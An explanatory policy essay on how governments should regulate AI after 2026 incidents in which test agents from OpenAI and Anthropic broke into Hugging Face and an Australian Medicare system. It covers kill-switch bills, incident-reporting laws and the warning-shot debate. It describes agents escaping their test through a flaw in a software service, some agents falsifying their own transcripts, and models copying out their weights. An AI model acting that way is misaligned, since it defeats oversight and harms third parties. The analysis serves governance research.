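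The choice between these arguments matters for self-improving systems because a developer can use such a system internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. If the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish a loss of control but has little power over the work that leads up to one. The companies may also object to the timing, since the attack on Hugging Face took place in July and the Act, according to Reuters, took effect on 2 August.

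If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has not yet fined either company over the break-ins.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft Lieu posted carries a printed date of 13 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had said anything in public. The breach therefore cannot explain why they wrote the bill, although Nairametrics called it a direct response to recent incidents. The breach may explain why the bill got so much attention, and perhaps why its sponsors introduced it that week. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill.

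The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules. Companies would then have to keep the technical ability to stop an AI system, cut off its users and shut it down. Two thresholds limit the rules to large developers:

- Developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

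A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The draft lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

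Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the ordinary maximum would exceed that revenue. For a company with twenty times that revenue, it would be about 7 percent of daily revenue.

None of the four kinds of incident includes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because a good test is supposed to provoke bad behaviour, and developers might test less if they had to report it every time.

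It also means the Hugging Face breach would probably have fallen outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles to covering it: the breach began inside a test, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The second obstacle may be the smaller one, because the draft defines a covered company partly by whether it offers a system to others, but defines a covered system only by the cost of computing. OpenAI could therefore qualify as a covered company because of an older model it sells, and the rules would then arguably extend to its unreleased models.

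The testing exclusion is harder to get around. Officials could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that the test no longer met this definition once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The Commission reasons similarly about the AI Act. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running, and that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. Congress could settle this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

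Anthropic's three break-ins raise the same problem. The Medicare breach might count as a loss of control, because the agent was collecting spending figures and nobody was attacking it to find its weaknesses. Even then, the 15 days to report it would start only when OpenAI noticed, so the bill would have done nothing about the six weeks or more before that. The report would also have gone to US officials, and the Australian government would have depended on them to pass it on.

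A shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until a week later. Before then, officials would not have known which company to send an order to.

If officials apply the revenue threshold to each system separately, a new model would be exempt from the rules until the calendar year after it had earned $500 million. A company that replaced its models every three months might never have its current one covered. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions every year.

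### Congress and the midterm elections

By 5 October the bill had 11 cosponsors, nine of them Democrats, and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is a broader oversight bill that also deals with self-improvement. It grew out of a draft its sponsors published in June, so it too was under way before the break-ins. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules can displace state ones, but he says he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. Supporters of data-breach bills were divided over the same question before the Equifax breach.

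The elections of 3 November changed the bargaining by giving Democrats control of the House from January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. The next day, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep state laws that protect people more than the Act does and override weaker ones. The election may have made that concession easier to win, but the timing is weak evidence for this. No revised text had appeared by 26 November.

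Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the weeks before the new members arrive. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. But the incoming majority has a reason to wait, since it can expect a stronger bill next year, and Lieu is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure. Neither AI bill became law before the midterms, unlike the drug amendments of 1962, and so far the vote has mainly affected who will write the next version. President Trump would still have to sign whatever Congress passes, or Congress would need the votes to override a veto.

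### Why a small harm drew so much attention

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in these break-ins. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor. The Equifax breach affected far more people, but legislators did less in response.

One difference is that a program breaking out of its test and into another company's computers is easy to picture, and reports kept appearing. OpenAI called the first case "unprecedented". Anthropic's disclosure came nine days later, and the Medicare breach became public in September. In October Virkkunen also mentioned agents from Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links growing unease around the world to these incidents. Kuran and Sunstein's account of availability predicts this, because each report made the earlier ones easier to recall.

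In Australia the victim was also the government, through a health scheme that the whole country uses. The late email gave ministers a complaint that voters could understand without knowing anything about AI. It also showed that a company whose agent breaks into a government website does not have to tell the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring such reports. Their support makes such a law more likely to pass, but reporting is probably one of the least burdensome duties Australia could impose on them, so they might still oppose a licensing requirement or an outside veto.

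People were probably worried about AI before any of this became public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced his turn towards regulation in July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In his *Television interview* with the ABC, the national broadcaster, the interviewer asked whether voters' anxiety about jobs and safety was behind the switch. Albanese answered that the government could either let the change run its course or shape it. Baumgartner and Jones would expect a failure to do most damage to an industry like this one, whose public image was already getting worse.

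Other signs of an open policy window were missing. No group of injured people came forward to keep public attention on the break-ins. Hugging Face, the best-known victim, did not campaign for a regulator, and its chief executive said the incident proved that companies should work on AI safety openly and together. Without visible casualties, the response up to December looked more like the one after the Equifax breach than the one after the elixir deaths, with reviews and committee reports but no statute.

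### Too slow or too broad?

The case that governments moved too slowly rests on timing. By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The American drug laws of 1962 and 1938 were enacted 87 and 257 days after comparable events. To match the 1938 law, Congress would have to pass an AI law by 4 April 2027, and AI systems, unlike the elixir that prompted that law, keep changing while Congress deliberates. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours.

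Australia also had a plan for ten binding guardrails but dropped it six months before the Medicare breach. It is hard to say whether the guardrails would have made an American company report what its agent had done. A law passed in August might well have contained the same testing exclusion as H.R. 9917, which would have exempted the event that prompted the law.

Critics on the other side think governments are using a minor harm to justify powers they could not otherwise get. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the system at Hugging Face was largely doing what its developers had told it to do, and that a government shutdown order is very unlikely to come in time to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do no more than meet the official standard, when they might otherwise have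 competed to be safer.

The bill's text partly supports the critics. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires any harm, so the department could order a shutdown after a system had pursued an unintended goal without hurting anyone. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would be treated as denied if officials did not answer within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. The draft requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, a limit the court could enforce.

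Reason's article also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction, which is hard to reconcile with a draft dated 13 July. A better criticism is that its sponsors already had a remedy and presented it as the answer to a breach that it would not have stopped and probably would not have covered. Kefauver used the thalidomide crisis in a similar way, and doctors still value the resulting law, so a proposal's origin is a poor guide to its worth.

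The harm was small, but a near miss can reveal a serious fault. Governments need to show that the same failure could do serious harm elsewhere, and the more power they ask for, the more evidence they need. The Medicare breach is enough to justify a duty to report, because OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency whose system its agent had entered, and a reporting rule would impose little burden. A criminal offence or a power to shut down a widely used system needs stronger evidence. Albanese said that a similar failure "in other areas" might be more serious, which is plausible, but his government has not released the full review, apparently on national security grounds. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether the agencies found evidence for his claim.

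## Whether to regulate before the first major failure

Governments can write binding rules for AI now, or wait for a serious failure and base the rules on what they learn from it. Australia faced this choice in 2025, when it shelved its mandatory AI guardrails. Governments still have the choice because the break-ins of 2026 did little harm.

### The case for learning from failure

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a well-known defence of waiting, *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try new things on a small scale and correct their mistakes. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, because people mostly learn what is good and bad about a technology by using it. He also thought that a society that never meets small dangers becomes worse at coping with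 large ones. Short (1990) explains in the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky judged policies by their net benefit, which includes whatever people lose when a rule keeps a useful product from them.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island did not change Wildavsky's mind. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote within days of the accident, he replied that accidents happen because risk is part of life.

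Guarding against a harm that never comes can also do harm. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, summarises the argument that richer people can buy better food, safer homes and more medical care, so an expensive rule can lead to deaths by making people poorer. A ban can also drive people to a substitute they know less about, as Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, explains in a discussion of chemicals. An AI law that covered only the best-known models might similarly push users towards free, downloadable ones that nobody has tested.

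A legislature that regulates a technology early also has to guess at its effects. In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) called this problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects, and by the time the effects are plain, too many people depend on it to change it easily. In 1908, for example, a government could have changed the design of cars without much trouble, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution. The dilemma doesn't favour waiting, since late control is as difficult as early prediction.

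An early rule based on a wrong guess can be hard to correct. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that premature rules lock in early designs and protect large companies from small ones. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check their users' ages, two small networks struggled: Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson would mostly leave new technologies to the general law on fraud, injury and property, which judges can extend case by case.

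A lawsuit in California may show how well the state's computer-access law works for AI agents. An advocacy group sued OpenAI under that law on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and has not asked for money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

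### Failures that nobody can learn from

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the error. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, a society would have to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. These two conditions conflict for self-improving AI. Nobody can predict well what a long series of successors will do, which by his reasoning favours waiting. But a system that copied itself beyond its developer's reach might leave no way to recover, which favours acting first.

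Short points out that backups reduce risk only when one part can fail without the others failing too. Copies of an AI model do not meet this condition. Every pharmacy that runs the same labelling software has the same fault. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without much attention to who bears them. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

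To learn from a failure, people must also be able to find its cause. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, but never learns exactly what went wrong inside it.

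This is a serious objection to waiting, but it applies better to faults inside a model than to faults in the systems around it. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) explains that the agents in OpenAI's test could reach an internal service for downloading approved software, and got out through a flaw in that service. Engineers can fix such a flaw without understanding why the model exploited it.

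*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper on very rapid self-improvement, warns that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. Governments that started on them only after extremely advanced AI had arrived would be too late.

Some industries have managed serious risks despite Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes, although Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. In both industries, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and lessons spread quickly because a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. The article finds control harder where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. People use AI for almost anything, but only a few companies train the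 most capable models, so rules on training may be easier to enforce than rules on use.

### Will there be a warning shot?

Much of the disagreement among AI writers is about whether a "warning shot" will come, meaning a failure small enough to survive and alarming enough to change policy. The hopeful view is that such a failure would lead countries to cooperate and developers to put safety ahead of speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes this view to 2019 writing by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

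*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect a warning shot. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might misjudge its abilities and attempt something it cannot finish. It might also act too soon if it predicted retraining would change its goals. Slow progress would leave more time for such partial failures.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a clear warning may never come. In their view, an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw a different lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly for defence. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but Yudkowsky and Soares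 point out that even the possibility did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an analysis that also favours acting now, breaks the question into eight conditions. The event has to be likely, and early enough for governments to respond. It has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result. Someone also has to have a workable response ready.

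A pandemic caused by AI would probably be hard to blame on AI, because investigators might never establish where the virus came from, and it might increase demand for AI in medicine. The problem with cyberattacks is that people get used to them. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, yet it caused petrol queues and prompted the White House to get involved.

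Developers might also hear a warning and change nothing, because they are racing each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which nearly the whole prize goes to whoever builds human-level AI first. In this model, a warning raises every developer's estimate of the damage but leaves the prize as it was, so they keep racing, and those that trust themselves more than their rivals may speed up. The model predicts a lasting effect only if governments change the incentives, for instance by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This prediction is weaker if a developer that finishes second can still do well. Senator Josh Hawley proposed roughly this kind of liability at the September hearing that Liu describes: "if you break it, you pay for it". But senators at the same hearing disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, so the pressure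 to race affects legislators too.

The break-ins of 2026 partly support both sides. They were the kind of partial failure the hopeful side expected, and many people called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes three readings of the attack that emerged within about a week. Enthusiasts admired what the models could do, campaigners against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) renewed their call for a ban, and security specialists blamed OpenAI for building a poor test environment. Klonick largely agrees with the specialists and thinks a kill switch addresses the wrong problem.

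In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the world had met earlier warning signs with a collective shrug. The response in 2026 was stronger, but the pessimists were right that people could see the same event and disagree about what to do.

### A comparison with invented figures

Whether to regulate before the first major failure depends partly on how much expected loss an early rule would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a major AI failure has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost $2 trillion. These figures are not estimates. The expected loss is then $40 billion a year. If legislators could write a rule today that prevents 30 percent of that loss, it would save an expected $12 billion a year.

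Now suppose the first failure would show how to write a better rule that prevents 60 percent, worth $24 billion a year, and that a country with the early rule could never replace it. If the failure is recoverable, waiting leaves a country $12 billion a year better off than acting early. If it is unrecoverable, nobody gets to use the better rule. The expected advantage of waiting is therefore $12 billion a year multiplied by the chance of recovery.

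| Chance that the first failure is unrecoverable | Expected yearly advantage of the later rule, after the failure | Years of that advantage needed to make up for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12 billion | 50 |
| 25% | $9 billion | 67 |
| 50% | $6 billion | 100 |
| 90% | $1.2 billion | 500 |

The last column shows the cost of waiting. If the chance of a first failure is 2 percent a year, it takes 50 years on average to happen, and a country without a rule gives up $12 billion in each of those years, or $600 billion in total. The table also assumes that an unrecoverable failure costs the same $2 trillion, which makes waiting look better than it is.

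The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can replace the early rule. If legislators can replace it, they save $12 billion a year now and $24 billion a year after the failure, and the only advantage of waiting is that companies avoid the cost of complying in the meantime. American drug law developed roughly this way, with an approval rule in 1938 that Congress strengthened in 1962. Klonick gives a less encouraging example, the privacy rules that led websites to show cookie notices. The rules are fairly ineffective, but building the political agreement needed to replace them is very hard.

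If complying with the early rule cost companies $5 billion a year, the rule would be worth having only if the yearly chance of failure were above about 0.8 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would save $3 billion, which is less than it cost. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the danger, and notes that in some economic models, slower adoption of AI is better when the possible damage is large, which assumes that someone can estimate the damage in advance. For a kind of failure that has never happened, any estimate is partly a guess. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid early rules if they are expensive, but a much weaker one if they are cheap.

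### Delay counted in generations

Waiting to regulate a self-improving system has another drawback, because the system changes while officials deliberate. The number of generations built during a delay equals the length of the delay divided by the time it takes to build one generation. The table compares generation times of 90 and 10 days, both assumed for illustration.

| Delay | Generations at 90 days each | Generations at 10 days each |
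|---|---|---|
| 15 days, the reporting limit in the AI Kill Switch Act | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 84 days, from the Medicare breach to OpenAI's notice | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| 257 days, from the first elixir reports to the 1938 Act | 2.9 | 26 |
| 18 months, an invented public inquiry | 6 | 55 |

If each generation took ten days, a company could meet the 15-day reporting limit and still have replaced the failed model before its report arrived. The inquiry would end with a detailed account of a model about 55 generations old. The number of generations can exaggerate the change, since 55 small revisions may matter less than one large one. But any of those generations could have inherited the original fault.

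Generation times may also shrink if each successor speeds up work on the next. Suppose the first generation takes 30 days and each later one takes a fifth less time than the last. The first five take 30, 24, 19.2, 15.4 and 12.3 days, or about 101 days in total. However many follow, the total stays below 30 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 150 days. Taken literally, this example implies that a developer would build an unlimited number of successors within five months.

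Limits on computing and experiments would break this pattern. Training a model takes computation, and a data centre can do only so much in a day. Better algorithms can reduce the amount needed, but not to zero, and new chips and power stations take months or years to build. Researchers, human or AI, also have to run experiments to learn whether a change helps, and some changes show their effects only after days of training.

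If these limits kept every generation to at least ten days, generation times would stop shrinking after the fifth, and an 18-month inquiry would span about 50 generations. If each successor also needed more computing power than the last and the supply did not grow, generation times would start to lengthen.

Short generation times are a problem for early rules too. If each generation takes ten days, a rule written two years before a failure would be 73 generations old when the failure happened. A list of forbidden training methods would probably be useless by then, while a rule about who may inspect a model and who may halt its training could still work.

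### Agreeing the response beforehand

Governments can take a middle course by agreeing on draft rules, powers and triggers beforehand and using them when a failure comes. This fits Collingridge's answer to his dilemma. He recommended decisions that people could later reverse or correct, because he did not expect them to get better at predicting a technology's effects.

Drafting a bill in advance is the easiest way to prepare, and it lets legislators act before a policy window closes, but they still have to vote on it. Even the 87 days that Congress took to tighten drug law in 1962 would be enough time for almost nine generations of a self-improving system, if each took ten days. Legislators can avoid that delay by enacting a power beforehand that officials may use only after a defined trigger. In 1937 the bill to strengthen the FDA's powers was still pending, so the agency had to rely on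 a labelling offence to seize Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed that Congress create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the board that investigates American plane crashes. The body would have staff and legal powers from the start. It would open a case only on a clear trigger and would have to keep to that incident, so it would hardly affect companies with no serious incidents.

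Officials do not have to wait for a real victim either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes the question of how to set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes testing models at set intervals to give a running indicator of catastrophic risk. Wildavsky might have approved of both, since they are ways to encounter a danger on a small scale.

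The main weakness of the middle course is that legislators set the triggers in quiet times, when companies are watching more closely than the public. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote on X that the legislature's version would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Bores has an interest in defending his bill, but Arnold made a similar criticism to Booth, saying the law's threshold is so high that companies will report "only the most grievous incidents".

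Officials can also use powers prepared in advance for the wrong purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some American officials wanted to topple Iraq's government before the attacks of September 2001, then used the attacks as an excuse, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. They cite this as a sign that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready. The example is also a good reason to require officials to show how a failure is connected to the power they want to use.

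Officials also can't use powers prepared in advance if they never hear about the failure. A duty to report therefore has to be in force before the first major failure, even if the more burdensome rules take effect only after a triggering event.

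## Reporting failures and near misses in time

No law required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and the company took 84 days to do so. A legislature that wants earlier reports has to decide which events must be reported, by whom, to whom and how quickly. It also has to decide what to publish and how to protect the people who report.

### The choices in a reporting duty

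If the law requires reports only of events that caused harm, nobody has to report a wrong label that a pharmacist notices and throws away. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts events that could have caused harm. But someone then has to decide which of these many possible events are worth reporting.

The pharmacist saw one label. The software company can see error logs from 4,000 shops, but it may not know that any of the labels were wrong. If only the company has a duty to report, incidents that its monitoring misses will go unreported. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

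A regulator can act on the reports it receives, but people are wary of admitting failures to an office that can punish them. They will probably tell a neutral body more, although it can't order anyone to fix anything. A report written on the first day contains little, and one written after two months may come too late, so in many reporting systems people submit a short notice first and a full account later.

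A legislature can also combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory reports above a threshold alongside voluntary channels. In American aviation, for example, airlines must report accidents, and a separate voluntary system collects near misses.

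### How aviation came to collect near misses

On 1 December 1974, strong winds forced TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport, to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was about 44 miles out. The crew thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The controller assumed the pilots would keep clear of the hills themselves. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

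About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had recently started an internal programme for reporting such errors, so the crew reported theirs and the airline warned its other pilots. TWA's pilots never got the warning, because the industry had no system for sharing warnings between airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

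A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then detach the strip of the form with the reporter's name and send it back as proof of the report. If other crews could run into the same hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. It also publishes accounts without names in a searchable database and a monthly bulletin.

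In return, the FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend his or her licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way, as long as four conditions hold:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to do the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

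The immunity covers only the penalty, and the FAA can still record the violation. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot who drifts off course by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it, while one who flies drunk gains nothing from reporting it.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976. In recent years it has received about 100,000 a year, or roughly 400 every working day.

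The reports can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose what to send. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in public collections of AI incidents. A rising count may mean that the technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that newspapers have become more interested. Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven, so researchers can work out a rate. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles driven would be the number of tasks they ran, which California's AI law does not require in an incident report.

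### Chernobyl and warnings between countries

Governments can withhold warnings from each other, as airlines did. When a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials first looked for a leak at their own plant, then traced the fallout to the Soviet Union and asked the Soviet government about it. The Soviet government announced the accident on the television news that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

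The delay mattered because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them before exposure or within hours of it. Poland, which had detected the fallout itself, began handing them out on 29 April.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force a month later. When an accident may physically affect other countries, the country where it happened must notify them at once, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and the country must then supply details such as the weather and the likely path of the release. The duty applies even when a release is only likely, so a country can't wait for proof of harm. The agency had already published voluntary guidelines in 1985, which helps explain how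 governments agreed so quickly. But the convention sets no penalty for failing to notify, and the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it could affect others.

The United States and China took a much smaller step on AI in 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

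A channel between two governments is useful for preventing one from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. Governments also have no obligation to use a channel unless they agree on what they must report. Secrecy may be a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear power, because a model that copied itself to a server abroad might go undetected, whereas fallout set off detectors in Sweden.

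Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some rules exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
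4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and how severe is it?
6. Do countries have to cooperate to contain it?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems or countries may share?

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert to other countries, and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harm that builds up gradually. In one case, xAI's Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image on its own might rate as moderate harm, so the case qualified only because the fourth criterion let an assessor count them together.

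The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify under the third criterion, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The Medicare breach might too, in which case Australia would have had a claim to prompt notice. But no government has adopted these criteria, and they apply only after someone has reported the incident.

### The AI reporting laws

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. No US federal law clearly requires this, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*.

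| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident: one of three kinds of actual harm, or a model's deception of its developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
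| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident: one of four kinds of harm (to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, or property and the environment) | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

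California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. It does not have to name later models that the failed one helped to build. For a self-improving system, that may be the most useful information for an official, because those later models could all have the same fault.

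### Why the attack on Hugging Face barely fits

OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face, but it is doubtful whether any of these laws required it to. New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition that all three states use. With one preliminary question added, the analysis for California runs as follows:

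1. Was a frontier model involved? SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Public information does not settle whether the unreleased model that did most of the damage was that large, though the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, may have been.
2. Did the incident kill or injure anyone, or do catastrophic damage? It did not, which rules out three of the four categories. Only deception is left.
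3. Did the models deceive OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring? In July nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later accounts describe some agents falsifying their own transcripts, which makes this easier to argue.
4. Did it happen outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour? Probably. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws, and had not set out to see whether they would deceive it or attack a real company.
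5. Did the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe? This is the hardest condition to meet. The attack did little financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat.

An incident in the deception category must meet every remaining condition. California officials concluded that this incident did not reach the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

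Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer may have to investigate before it knows whether it must report, even though the report is meant to let officials start asking questions. The narrow definition was deliberate. The changes to the bill listed in a California State Assembly analysis include limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the European law raises different problems. Article 55 applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the more capable of the two models. It released the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If Sol brings the incident under the Act, a proper report would also have to cover the unreleased model, because serious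 incidents include those a model caused indirectly.

The attack also has to count as a "serious incident". Of the four kinds of harm, only serious harm to property plausibly applies, and in this part of the Act "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines address this problem by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. They mention a model copying out its own parameters, which suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a developer could contest this reading.

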